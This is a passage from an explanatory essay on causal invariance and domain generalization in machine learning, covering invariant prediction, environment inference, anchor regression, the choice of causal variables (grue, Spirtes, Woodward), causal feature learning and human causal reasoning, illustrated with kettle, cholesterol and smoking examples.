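Most of the advantage of using all features disappeared when the causal set was defined less strictly. Three of the five methods then did slightly better without the features outside that set, but the most accurate method still did best with all features.

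### Why did the causal features do worse?

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden common causes. A state's economic policies, for example, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the policies aren't in the data, the link between income and food stamps will differ from state to state, even if income is a cause. Other features can then help by serving as proxies for the missing feature. In the kettle example, nobody recorded the cold weather that lengthened the wait, so heavy coats in the hallway would improve the prediction even though they don't affect how long the kettle takes.

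They demonstrate the effect in simulations, where adding a stand-in for the hidden cause reduced the error. The evidence that this explains the real data is less direct. They found that the features, the target and the relations between them all differed across environments, as we would expect if there were hidden common causes. But a change in the target's own mechanism, such as new rules on who qualifies for food stamps, could also explain part of that pattern.

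Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that Nastl and Hardt treat the chosen features as stable in their comparison. In the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage over using only the causal ones, many features classed as causal, such as place of birth and race in predicting income, had relations to the target that shifted strongly between environments, while the relations of many non-causal features hardly shifted. Either some features were misclassified or the data lacked important common causes, and in both cases the theory doesn't predict that the "causal" features will do better.

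They add a simulation based on the equation

y = a·x + s·b·r + noise,

where x is meant to be the causal feature and r the non-causal one, and s is 1 in training. (They use several non-causal features, but one is enough to show the point.) If s stays at 1, a model that uses both features predicts better. If s changes to −1, the model that uses only x is better. When x and r are independent and average zero, the two models break even at s = ½, so r is worth using as long as it keeps more than half of its old influence.

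As written, though, the equation makes r an input to y, so r would normally count as a cause of y with an unstable effect. The simulation therefore shows that a predictor should avoid features whose relation to the target reverses, whether or not they cause it.

Another objection is that the usual tests contain few such reversals. Across many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the original environment are also more accurate in the new one, a pattern called accuracy on the line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that these benchmarks don't contain the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets for exceptions to the pattern. They found coherent groups of examples, sometimes more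 than half of a test set, on which models with higher accuracy in the original environment did worse. Average accuracy over a whole test set can therefore hide failures on many of its examples.

A search designed to find exceptions will tend to find some, but groups of that size are hard to dismiss. They show that good average accuracy doesn't make every correlation in a model safe, though not that restricting the model to causal features would have helped. Nastl and Hardt say supporters of causal methods should produce real data sets where the methods succeed, and suggest predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital as a candidate.

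### The claim that survives

A feature is worth using for prediction if it adds information and its relation to the target, given the other features in use, will hold where the prediction is needed. Effects of the target, and features that share a cause with it, can meet both conditions, and a cause can fail to, so "use only causal features" is the wrong rule.

Causal knowledge shows what could break the relation between each feature and the target. If a model uses all of the target's direct causes, only a change in the target's own mechanism can break the relation it relies on. Adding a symptom introduces a second risk, because the way the disease produces the symptom may also change. A correlation that comes from a shared cause can break when someone interferes with either variable, as with the tidal barrier and the street lamp. Using only direct causes makes sense for someone who must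 prepare for arbitrarily large changes of these kinds, because the worst-case guarantee applies there. Someone who expects milder changes, like most of those in Nastl and Hardt's data, will usually predict better by including the other features.

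## Who decides which environments count?

The result of an invariance test depends on which environments someone chooses to include. In homes with quarter-litre cups, both the water and the cups on the tray pass the test. Adding an office where the tray is always full makes the cups fail, although nothing in the homes has changed. A critic could conclude that the analyst decides which features are spurious by choosing the environments, and that the method only works out the consequences of that choice.

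### A definition that already mentions the causes

Arjovsky and colleagues want a predictor that works in a very large set of environments, most of them hypothetical. One of their examples is an environment where someone has switched off the Sun. They can't admit every conceivable change, because some would make the target impossible to predict. An intervention therefore belongs to the set only if it meets three conditions:

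- The causal graph still has no cycles.
- The average of Y given its causal parents stays the same.
- The variance of Y given its parents stays within a finite range.

A predictor is therefore invariant across the whole set exactly when it uses only the parents of Y. But the second condition already refers to the parents, so this result is less informative than it seems.

Suppose someone rewrote that condition to require the same average wait for a given number of cups in every environment. The number of cups would then be invariant by definition, and the office with the full tray would no longer count as an environment. A home with a 1.5-kilowatt kettle and half as much water per guest would count, because the wait per cup is the same there. The wait per litre is twice as long in that home, so the amount of water would fail the test.

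The original definition is still better. In the home with the weak kettle, the cups stay reliable only because the household happens to use half the water. When more guests turn up, the water stays reliable without a coincidence, because guests don't alter the kettle. This second kind of reliability is Haavelmo's autonomy, and whether a kitchen has it is a question of fact.

The circularity is also less of a problem in practice than in theory, because the analyst needs to know only that the environments in the data didn't change the target's mechanism and doesn't have to list every valid environment. For example, a tea-maker can know that a bigger party doesn't affect the kettle before knowing whether to measure water or count cups.

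### Two explanations for the same data

Often the data come from several environments, but nobody has recorded which example came from which. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that invariance can't identify the right features in such data without further assumptions. Their example has a label and two features, which they illustrate with the shape and color of a digit. Each feature either matches the label or doesn't, and there are two equally common environments. Two causal explanations fit the pooled data:

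- Shape causes the label and matches it 75% of the time. Color is an effect of the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- Color causes the label and matches it 85% of the time. Shape is an effect of the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

The table shows how often each combination occurs.

| What matches the label | Pooled data | Shape is the cause: environments 1 and 2 | Color is the cause: environments 1 and 2 |
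|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and color | 63.75% | 60% and 67.5% | 68% and 59.5% |
| Only shape | 11.25% | 15% and 7.5% | 12% and 10.5% |
| Only color | 21.25% | 20% and 22.5% | 17% and 25.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 5% and 2.5% | 3% and 4.5% |

Both explanations average out to the same pooled column, so data from the separate environments can show which is right, but no amount of pooled data can. If shape is the cause, the two rows where shape matches add up to 75% in each environment, while the total for color changes. If color is the cause, the two rows where color matches add up to 85% in each environment.

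Lin and colleagues built an image collection for each explanation and trained several methods on both. One method, EIIL, tries to infer the missing environment labels. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) describes how EIIL starts from an ordinary model and looks for a division of the examples that suits invariant learning. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) explains that the best division is the one in which invariance fails as badly as possible. An invariant learning method then treats the resulting groups as environments. In the test environment, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

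| Method | Environment labels given? | Test accuracy when shape is the cause | Test accuracy when color is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training on the causal feature alone | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Given the environment labels, IRM found the causal feature both when it was shape and when it was color. EIIL did just as well when the cause was shape, but far worse than chance when it was color. In the pooled data, color matches the class label more often than shape does, so an ordinary model relies on color, and EIIL then treats color as the feature to remove. In the original EIIL experiments, too, the method found useful environments only when its first model relied on the spurious feature.

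Lin and colleagues' general theorem extends the example to any pooled distribution of this kind. There is always another causal explanation that produces exactly the same distribution, but under which part of the spurious features is invariant. A method without environment labels can still succeed, but only by making a further assumption, such as that an ordinary model learns the spurious feature first. That assumption happens to hold in Colored MNIST.

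### Guessing the environments

Full environment labels aren't the only remedy. Lin and colleagues show that an additional variable Z, such as the date or place of each observation, can be enough. Their method learns to divide the examples by Z into the groups where its current predictor is least invariant, and trains the predictor to remain invariant even there. Under some technical assumptions, it finds the right features if two conditions hold:

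- Once the causes of Y are known, no grouping based on Z provides any more information about Y.
- For every spurious feature, some grouping based on Z changes the feature's relation to Y.

Both conditions are also necessary. The method discards a real cause if the first fails and keeps a spurious feature if the second fails. The first condition rules out any Z that is a direct cause or effect of Y. It also rules out assigning each example to a group based on its features and label, which is what EIIL does.

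In a test on house prices, the training houses were built from 1900 to 1950 and the test houses in the following fifty years. With the year of construction as Z, the method had an average test error of 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ordinary training and 0.96 for EIIL. IRM had an error of 0.45 when the researchers split the training period into decades and used those as environments. Learning a division from the year worked better than this arbitrary one.

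In a test on satellite data, models trained on other continents had to recognize types of land cover in Africa. Accuracy was 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate violating the first condition, since climate itself helps to predict land cover. They were less strict in another experiment, which predicted whether a person in a photograph was smiling. One of the seven attributes they used as Z was high cheekbones, which a smile probably makes more visible. If so, Z included an effect of the target. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 47.6% with one attribute to 67.3% with all seven, so the method may still work when the condition is slightly violated.

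More recent work has tried to reduce the information the user must supply. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, describe the problem as a "fundamental paradox", because we need environments to find spurious correlations, but we need to know about spurious correlations to choose environments. Their system creates environments by transforming the training examples, for instance by rotating images, and learns which transformations to use during training. The adaptive versions of IRM and similar methods improved accuracy in the worst cases. But the user still supplies the family of transformations, and including rotation already assumes that orientation shouldn't matter, which would be a mistake if the task were to tell a 6 from a 9.

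Other researchers look for groups in the data. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) clusters photographs of wheat by their general appearance, and the clusters closely match the regions where the photographs were taken. But the wheat heads the system has to find also affect a photograph's appearance, so the clusters may partly reflect the target, which could make them fail Lin and colleagues' first condition.

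*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) forms groups from batch numbers or clusters and checks that the features carry some information about the group, since an invariance penalty would otherwise have no effect. The check can detect a useless grouping, but a grouping that passes may still be misleading.

Researchers don't agree on what makes an inferred environment good. EIIL picks the division that makes an existing model look least invariant, in order to expose the model's weaknesses. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assigns trajectories of physical systems to environments so that the resulting model predicts as well as possible. Both criteria can be sensible, but they may produce different environments.

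### How large a change?

Even a complete list of environments leaves open how far the features can move in future. The causal parents owe their special status to the assumption that there is no limit. In the model where X1 causes Y and X2 is an effect of Y, let all the noise have variance 1. Suppose a rule puts weight c on X2 and weight 1 − c on X1. If something outside the model shifts X2 by t, the rule's mean squared error is

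(1 − c)² + c² + c²t²

If t can be arbitrarily large, so can the error, unless c is zero. Similarly, the weight on X1 has to equal X1's true effect on Y, because with any other weight the error grows as X1 moves further. The worst-case guarantee for causal predictors in linear models depends on this reasoning.

If the shift can't exceed a limit s, the weight on X2 that minimizes the worst-case error is 1/(2 + s²). That is 1/2 for a limit of 0, 1/3 for a limit of 1 and 1/11 for a limit of 3. The weight is above zero for every finite limit, so the best rule still uses X2, which is an effect of the target. The benefit of using it shrinks as the limit grows, and at a limit of 3 the best rule has a worst-case error of 0.91, compared with 1 for the causal rule.

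Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a way to make this compromise using data. Their method, also called anchor regression, requires an anchor A, a variable that nothing else in the model influences, such as the location or batch of each observation. It then chooses coefficients that minimize

(mean squared error unrelated to A) + γ × (mean squared error explained by A)

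At γ = 1 this is ordinary regression, and a larger γ penalizes errors more heavily for varying with A. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the sum equals the worst-case error over all shifts that act in the same directions as A did in the training data and whose squared size is at most γ times as large.

Their main example has a hidden common cause H:

- A is +1 or −1, with equal probability
- H ← noise
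- X ← A + H + noise
- Y ← X + 2 × H + noise

Each noise term has variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1, but ordinary regression gives a slope of 1.67 because H tends to be high when X is high. With γ = 5, anchor regression gives a slope of 1.29. The table shows each rule's mean squared error when an outside shift replaces A in the equation for X.

| Shift in X | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal slope |
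|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 47.7 | 12.2 | 5.0 |

The causal slope predicts equally well whatever the shift in X, but it beats ordinary regression only for shifts larger than 2, and anchor regression only for shifts larger than about 3.5. Someone who knew that X would never shift by more than 2 would have no reason to use the causal slope for prediction.

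The direction of the change also matters. In a second example, the shift acts on the hidden cause H instead of on X. The causal slope then did worse than both ordinary and anchor regression at every shift size that Rothenhäusler and colleagues plotted, because a rule limited to X's own effect doesn't use the information X carries about H. Similarly, if a full kettle tends to go with cold tap water, a tea-maker who expects an unusually cold winter would do better to allow more than two minutes per litre.

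### What experiments and tests can settle

The best answer to the charge that environments are chosen arbitrarily is to get them from an experiment. Someone who fills the kettle to randomly chosen levels knows that the choice didn't alter the heating element. Peters and colleagues believe that researchers can often verify that an intervention didn't act on Y. This is more plausible when the intervention deletes a gene than when the environments are defined by how far pupils live from the nearest college.

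Where the condition holds, the circularity in Arjovsky and colleagues' definition stops being a practical problem. The experimenter can also distinguish the two explanations of the shape and color data, because the environments are on record. But an experiment shows only what happens under the changes someone thought to make. For example, if every guest gets a cup, varying the water a hundred times doesn't test whether the cups matter.

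Arjovsky and colleagues stress that we can test invariance. This rules out some arbitrary verdicts, because once the environments are fixed, an analyst can't choose whether the cups are invariant. Bühlmann notes, however, that the test covers only the observed environments, while the aim is usually to predict in others. A failed test shows that the relation has already changed somewhere, but a feature may pass only because the observed environments don't include the change that would make it fail.

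Passing the test is stronger evidence when the environments differ more. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this difference by how far the average values of the spurious features move between environments when the invariant features stay fixed. If these averages don't move, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are invariant. In one class of models, a learner needs about four times as much data when the difference is halved. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. The environments must also vary in enough directions, because a large change in one spurious feature gives no evidence about another that didn't change.

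*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives conditions under which the data are enough to identify the true set of invariant features. Invariance must break when a true feature is left out or a spurious one is added, and spurious features must not be able to compensate exactly for a missing true one. These requirements are reasonable but hard to check without already knowing the true set.

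Invariant causal prediction is less sensitive to the choice of environments than IRM, because once it correctly identifies a feature as a cause, adding more valid environments never reverses that result.

The method also tolerates some bad groupings. If the relation between Y and its causes is the same in every setting, it is also the same in any mixture of those settings. Pooling different experiments into one environment, as in the yeast study, therefore hides useful differences but does not create false ones. Peters and colleagues suggest pooling in several ways and combining the results, with a stricter significance level to account for the extra tests.

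This protection ends when the grouping depends on Y. If shape is the real cause in the pooled shape and color data, we could put eight in fifteen of the images whose shape matches the label and two in five of those whose shape doesn't into one group, and the rest into another. Shape would then match the label 80% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second, while color would match it 85% of the time in both. An invariance test on these groups would pick color, the effect, as the cause. Nobody would make these groups on purpose, but an algorithm that sorts examples by how well a model predicts their labels does something similar.

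In some applications, every available environment changes the target's mechanism, and the usual methods then have no valid data to work with. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, propose a way around this that relies on a stable effect of the target. Suppose again that night sweats affect 80% of people with a disease and 10% of everyone else. In the original clinics, 20% of smokers have the disease. In a new clinic, something has changed how smoking causes it, and nobody has diagnosed the patients yet, but 45% of the smokers report night sweats. If p is the share of smokers there with the disease, then

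0.8 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.45

so p is 50%. A predictor that assumed a stable link between smoking and the disease would still say 20%.

Goddard and Xiang prove when this kind of calculation is possible. Their method did better than the standard and invariance-based methods they compared it with, both in simulations and on data from the light tunnel, where they could use controlled interventions. The analyst must still assume that the symptom's mechanism is the same everywhere, but no longer has to assume this about the disease's mechanism.

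Experiments and careful grouping can establish whether an environment is a fair test of a feature, but not how large or what kind of change to prepare for. For anchor regression, Bühlmann suggests either deciding in advance how much protection is needed or leaving out one environment at a time and choosing the γ that gives the smallest worst-case error on the omitted data. Leaving out environments works well if future changes resemble past ones. If future changes might be much larger, the choice of γ depends on how much everyday accuracy the user would give up to avoid a rare, very large error.

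## Is there one correct way to divide a situation into variables?

An analyst with well-chosen environments still has to decide what to measure. The kettle examples describe a kitchen by its litres of water and number of cups, but other variables can describe it just as completely. With some of these variables, the number of cups no longer appears as a separate, spurious feature.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about induction in the 1940s. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Call a thing "grue" if it has been examined and is green, or has not been examined and is blue. Every examined emerald is then grue as well as green. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second hypothesis implies that the emeralds still in the ground are blue.

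Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, recounts Goodman's argument that whether a word's definition mentions observation depends on which words a speaker starts with. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue and observed, or green and unobserved. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would define green as "grue and observed, or bleen and unobserved". They would find "green" contrived for the same reason we might find "grue" contrived, which is that its definition mentions observation.

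### One kitchen, two sets of variables

As before, L is the litres of water, C the number of cups and Y the wait in minutes, with Y = 2 × L apart from noise. Now define two new variables:

- U = L + C/4
- V = L − C/4

No information is lost, because L = (U + V)/2 and C = 2 × (U − V). The rule for the wait becomes Y = U + V.

| Action | Effect on U and V | Effect on the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Pour in half a litre | both rise by 0.5 | 1 minute longer |
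| Add a cup to the tray | U rises by 0.25, V falls by 0.25 | none |
| Pour in a quarter of a litre and add a cup | U rises by 0.5, V stays the same | half a minute longer |

In the original description, water causes the wait and the cups are spurious. In the new one, both variables are causes, although each is partly about cups. Invariant causal prediction can't show which description to prefer. With enough data from the home, the mug household and the office, it returns L if the analyst recorded L and C. If the analyst recorded U and V, it returns both, because the rule Y = U + V holds everywhere and no smaller set has a stable relation to the wait.

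The two descriptions make the same predictions about the kitchen. Both imply that adding a cup and touching nothing else does not change the wait. A question about a fully specified change therefore has the same answer in either description. But whether a named feature matters depends on the choice of variables, and the proposal defines "substantive" and "spurious" for named features.

A change of variables can also alter the shape of the causal graph. Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, starts with a system in which A causes B and redescribes it using S = 2A + B and T = A + 2B. The system moves in steps:

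1. At each step, A takes the value of its noise e₁, and B becomes 3 times the previous A, plus its own noise e₂. Each noise term keeps the same value from step to step.
2. S therefore becomes 3 times the previous A plus 2e₁ + e₂, and T becomes 6 times the previous A plus e₁ + 2e₂.
3. Since 3A = 2S − T, each new variable depends on the previous values of both.
4. Once the system has settled, S and T stop changing, and solving for each gives S = T − (2e₁ + e₂) and T = (4S + e₁ + 2e₂)/3.

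The single arrow from A to B has become a loop in which S and T each depend on the other. Their noise terms are also correlated, although no hidden variable causes both. The correlation is 0.8 if e₁ and e₂ are independent and have equal variance. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends the result to linear structural equation models in general.

### What could break the tie

An obvious way to choose the variables is to ask which ones we can actually change, but Spirtes points out that the mathematics is symmetrical. A tea-maker can put out a cup without touching the kettle, whereas raising U while holding V fixed takes a coordinated change to the water and the tray. Someone who thinks in terms of U and V will see the extra cup as the coordinated change, since it raises one variable and lowers the other.

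Physics can give a reason to prefer the original variables to mixtures of them when the originals belong to separate places. Spirtes's example is a pair of particles, each with its own position. To change one mixture of the positions instantly without changing the other, someone would have to adjust both particles at once, and no signal could travel between them fast enough to coordinate this reliably. This argument doesn't apply to many variables social scientists study, because a country's GDP and inflation rate, or a person's intelligence and personality, aren't in separate places.

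What we can change also depends on our equipment. Suppose an office has a machine with one button, which adds a cup to the tray and a quarter of a litre to the kettle. Pressing it raises U and leaves V unchanged, so U is the easier variable for people in that office to set. Spirtes makes a similar point about medicine, where one drug might change a single kind of cholesterol and another might change the total without changing the difference between the kinds.

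One reason to prefer the original descriptions is that they are simpler, since Y has one cause instead of two and A → B has no loop. According to Spirtes, badly chosen variables tend to add arrows, loops and correlated noise, and he knew of no discovery algorithm provably reliable for graphs with both loops and correlated noise. There is also some reason to expect the simpler description to fit the physical situation. If separate outside influences act on the water and the cups, the noise in those two variables will be independent, while the noise in most mixtures of them won't be.

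A preference for independent noise doesn't always single out one description, though. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, infinitely many sets of variables have independent noise, much as many pairs of hidden variables can explain the same images. When the noise isn't Gaussian, one such set always exists, so finding it is weak evidence that its variables are the real ones. Looking for independence may still give useful warning of badly defined variables. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, break data down into independent components to detect such variables before they cause mistaken inferences.

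Woodward judges variables by several criteria. We should be able to set them independently of each other, the relations between them should hold in many circumstances, and their graph should have few arrows. He defends these criteria as means to causal explanation, and argues that once people agree on that goal, the system under study determines which variables serve it. In an ordinary kitchen, the criteria favor water and cups over U and V. In the office with the one-button machine, the criteria may conflict, because the variable that is easiest to set doesn't give the simplest graph.

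### Variables that mix different causes

U and V preserve all the information in L and C. Other variables lose some of it, and then even a question about a specific change may have no definite answer. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but it is the sum of two main kinds, LDL, which promotes the disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, imagines a trial in which patients kept at a medium total are 20% less likely to develop heart disease than patients kept at a high one. The result doesn't show what lowering the total would do for anyone else, because a medium total can consist of moderate amounts of both kinds or of a lot of LDL and little HDL, and these combinations affect the risk differently.

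Randomization doesn't help, because nothing in the trial shows that the variable is a mixture. Spirtes gives a case where there isn't even a natural way to choose between the possible interventions. The case has two switches and a variable that records only whether they are in the same position. Someone asked to change that variable alone could flip either switch, and the two actions may have different effects on whatever the switches control.

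Dong proposes that an intervention is well defined for a particular study if its effect on the outcome is definite enough and the researchers can use the intervention to identify that effect. An intervention on total cholesterol doesn't meet this standard for heart disease but might meet it for another outcome. Dong calls the choice of variables "highly pragmatic" and doubts that a general recipe exists.

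Woodward's 2003 definition of causation was relative to the set of variables under analysis, but he removed this relativity in 2008. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the original version, arguing that the theory exists to help people reason about what they could change. That seems a reasonable view of what a causal model is for, but accepting the relativity means that whether a feature matters under the proposal also depends on the set of variables used.

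### Which differences count?

Even a well-chosen variable can be too fine or too coarse. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, that pecks at anything red and nothing else. When Sophie pecks at some scarlet food, Yablo says the cause is that the food is red, not that it is scarlet, because she would still have pecked if it had been crimson. "Colored" would be too broad, since green food is also colored and Sophie wouldn't have pecked at it. A cause is proportional to its effect if it is as specific as the effect requires and no more.

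Causal feature learning, which Chalupka and colleagues developed between 2015 and 2017, turns a similar idea into a rule for grouping the values of a variable. Two values x₁ and x₂ belong together if

P(Y = y | do(x₁)) = P(Y = y | do(x₂)) for every value y of the target.

Two values of a variable belong in the same group if it makes no difference to the target which of them someone sets. Suppose a researcher describes the color of food by its hue, from 0 to 360 degrees, and the target depends only on whether the food is red. The rule then puts all the red hues in one group and all the others in a second. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* explains that this is the coarsest grouping in which every group has a single, definite effect. Total cholesterol breaks the rule because it groups states that have different effects on the heart.

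This is the most direct causal answer to when two situations count as the same. It also removes part of the problem of alternative variables if we apply it to complete states of the kitchen, since renaming a state doesn't change the wait that follows from it. Someone who uses L and C will group kitchens by L, and someone who uses U and V will get the same groups by using U + V.

Someone still has to supply the target and the range of states to be grouped. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that without limits on the variables, this kind of account either can't prefer coarse explanations or prefers ones that are too coarse. For example, if a variable has only the values scarlet and cyan, changing one to the other changes whether Sophie pecks, just as changing red to non-red does, so the account gives no reason to prefer red.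 The explanation becomes too coarse if Sophie also pecks when tickled, because the rule then puts red food and tickling in the same group.

*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* answers the first objection well. A statement about red and non-red is more informative than the statement about scarlet and cyan because it covers every hue and implies the other statement, which does not imply it. The second objection is harder to dismiss. If pecking is all that matters, grouping red food with tickling is correct, even if it sounds odd. Anyone who finds this grouping unacceptable must want to know something else, such as how the pecking comes about.

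Applying the rule directly would take a separate experiment for every value, which is infeasible for something like an image. Chalupka and colleagues prove a theorem that reduces the number of experiments needed. In observational data, a hidden common cause can make values with the same effect look different, but it almost never makes values with different effects look the same. Researchers can therefore group values by their observed relation to the target, then run one experiment per group to see which groups to merge. The exceptions are distributions in which separate quantities happen to cancel exactly.

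The method can find recognizable weather patterns without labels. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, ran it on 13,140 weekly maps of wind and sea temperature in the equatorial Pacific. It picked out a westerly wind together with the warm water of El Niño, and an easterly wind north of the equator together with the cold water of La Niña.

### Two brands of cigarette

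Kinney and Watson argue that the rule draws some unnecessary distinctions and misses some necessary ones. Their example uses invented figures for how smoking affects age at death. The last column gives the expected utility of each choice for an imaginary person who enjoys smoking a little but would much rather live long.

| Choice | Under 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or over | Expected utility |
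|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 2.6% | 25% | 69.8% | 2.6% | 1,772 |
| Another brand | 2.4% | 25% | 70.2% | 2.4% | 1,729 |
| No smoking | 0.1% | 5% | 94.8% | 0.1% | 1,947 |

The two brands differ by at most 0.4 percentage points in any column. The rule requires identical effects, so it keeps them separate, although "smoker" and "non-smoker" would be enough for most purposes. Causal feature learning also has a rule for coarsening the target, which merges two outcomes if they are equally likely under every intervention. Death before 50 and death after 90 are equally likely in every row, so this rule merges them.

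A tolerance for small differences would group the brands together, and the algorithm has one in practice, since it clusters similar values. But someone has to decide how small a difference to ignore. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in early deaths may not affect one person's choice, but among ten million smokers it would amount to 20,000 early deaths. No tolerance would separate early deaths from late ones, since their probabilities don't differ at all.

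Kinney and Watson's replacement uses the agent's utilities. It merges two outcomes only if the agent values them equally whatever the cause, so death before 50 stays separate from death after 90. It merges two choices if both have the highest expected utility available or if neither does. Not smoking has the highest expected utility here, so it merges the two brands as inferior choices.

The groups now depend strongly on what the agent wants, as the smoking table shows. We can represent someone who enjoys smoking more by adding 200 to the utility of every outcome for a smoker of either brand. Marlboro then scores 1,972, not smoking 1,947 and the other brand 1,929, so the rule groups the other brand with not smoking, even though the other brand causes far more early deaths. If we keep the original utilities but the person can't quit, Marlboro becomes the best remaining choice, and the rule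 separates the two brands, which it had grouped together when quitting was possible.

These results suggest that the rule is too crude, because it records only whether a choice is best. If an agent's best option disappeared, the rule would not help it rank the rest. Kinney and Watson's method for learning from observational data first groups choices with equal expected utility. Stopping at that step would preserve the ranking, but it would also separate the two brands again unless the agent ignored differences of 43 units.

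They ran their method on the Pacific data for an agent with a strong preference for water at 26°C. The method singled out one wind pattern, an extreme version of the westerly wind behind El Niño, and treated the others as much the same. They anticipate the objection that such a method only reflects the agent's interests and discovers nothing about the ocean, and answer that scientific discovery always serves goals. The objection also goes too far, because the agent's preferences affect which of the wind's effects are worth telling apart but not what the wind does to the water.

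Goals affect the grouping even before utilities are introduced, because choosing how finely to record the target partly determines which values are merged. If the target is only whether a person dies between 50 and 69, the probability is 25% for both brands, so the original causal rule merges them with no tolerance and no utilities.

### Revising variables until causes are invariant

People are rarely given a list of variables, but they still learn useful things about causes. The psychologist Patricia Cheng and her colleagues think that invariance guides them. Park, McGillivray and colleagues (2022), in *Causal invariance as a tacit aspiration*, propose that people expect a cause to work the same way whatever other causes are present. When it doesn't, people take this as a sign that they have described the cause badly, and look for a better description.

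One example is the belief that fiber helps to prevent metabolic syndrome. Whole fruit lowers a person's blood sugar, but fresh juice with the same amount of fiber doesn't and may even raise it, so the effect of fiber isn't invariant. A better description refers to the fiber's structure, since intact cell walls keep the sugar from reaching the gut too quickly. This description covers both cases and leads to new predictions. Apple sauce should be harmful because crushing breaks the cell walls, while guacamole should be fine because avocados contain little fructose.

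To notice a failure of invariance, people need to know what an invariant cause would have done, which depends on the kind of outcome. If the outcome is a matter of degree, the effects should add, so two lamps that each cast 1,000 lumens should together cast 2,000. If the outcome either happens or doesn't, and each of two causes would produce it half the time, the two together should produce it 75% of the time, because in a quarter of cases both causes would have produced it. Park and colleagues gave people the same data but varied whether people thought the outcome was a matter of degree or all-or-nothing. People's causal judgments followed the appropriate rule in each case.

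*Nodes from Arrows* (2026) tests more directly whether people revise their variables. Participants learned about some causes that worked independently and others that interacted, then judged new combinations. When causes interacted, people changed how they represented the cause and kept assuming invariance. These experiments provide evidence about how people choose variables, but they don't show that people end up with the right ones. Cheng doesn't claim this in *Humans’ Invariance Assumption*. She says the aim is knowledge that generalizes better, which is a matter of degree and depends on what the reasoner needs.

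The process would not reject the odd description of the kitchen, because U and V add up just as the two lamps do. One more unit of U adds a minute to the wait whatever the value of V, and the same goes for V. In general, if the original causes add up, so will any set of linear mixtures that preserves their information.

Rewriting an equation can also remove a failure of invariance without anyone learning anything new. An extra litre of water adds more minutes to the wait with a weaker kettle, so the effect of water isn't invariant. But doubling the water doubles the wait with any kettle, so on a logarithmic scale, water and power make separate contributions that add up, and the effect of water is invariant. In a reply to Cheng, Woodward mentions that adding a term to the equation for the product of the two causes can also restore invariance.

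The hardest case is a variable built like grue, such as one that picks out fiber with intact cell walls until the end of 2030 and fiber with crushed cell walls after that. It has fitted every meal so far exactly as well as "intact fiber" has, so invariance in past data can't count against it. Ichien and Cheng (2021), in *Revisiting Hume*, name parsimony alongside invariance as a constraint on causal beliefs, and parsimony seems to exclude a clause about 2030. But in a language built around variables of this kind, the definition of "intact" would need a date, as Goodman argued for "green".

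Warren's defense of green suggests a better answer. A green emerald would still have been green if nobody had looked at it, but it wouldn't have been grue. A defender of grue can insist that the unobserved stone would have been blue. Warren replies that this is a claim about the world, and that it conflicts with what we know about light and minerals. A defender who accepts the physics but disagrees about which possible situations are similar to ours no longer means the same thing by "would". In causal terms, being observed is not an input to the mechanism that gives an emerald its color, just as the date is not an input to digestion.

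That reply depends on existing theory, which people built mostly with ordinary variables. Invariance can therefore exclude grue-like variables only with the help of such theory, and some fields have less of it than others. Spirtes, for example, asks whether extraversion and agreeableness are real traits or mixtures of others. If the effects of the underlying traits add up, a search for invariant causes could settle on either the mixtures or the underlying traits.

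## Which changes should an agent with a given goal respond to?

A feature of a situation can improve an agent's forecast without affecting its choice of action. For example, a tea-maker who always stands by the kettle until it boils can predict the wait from the water level but has no use for the prediction. Kinney and Watson used an agent's utilities to decide which values of a variable to merge. Here the variables and the goal are fixed, and the question is which changes in the situation should change the agent's behavior.

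### What is worth observing

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also contains a decision, which the agent sets, and a utility, which measures how well the outcome serves the agent's goal. Arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out which observations can improve a decision.

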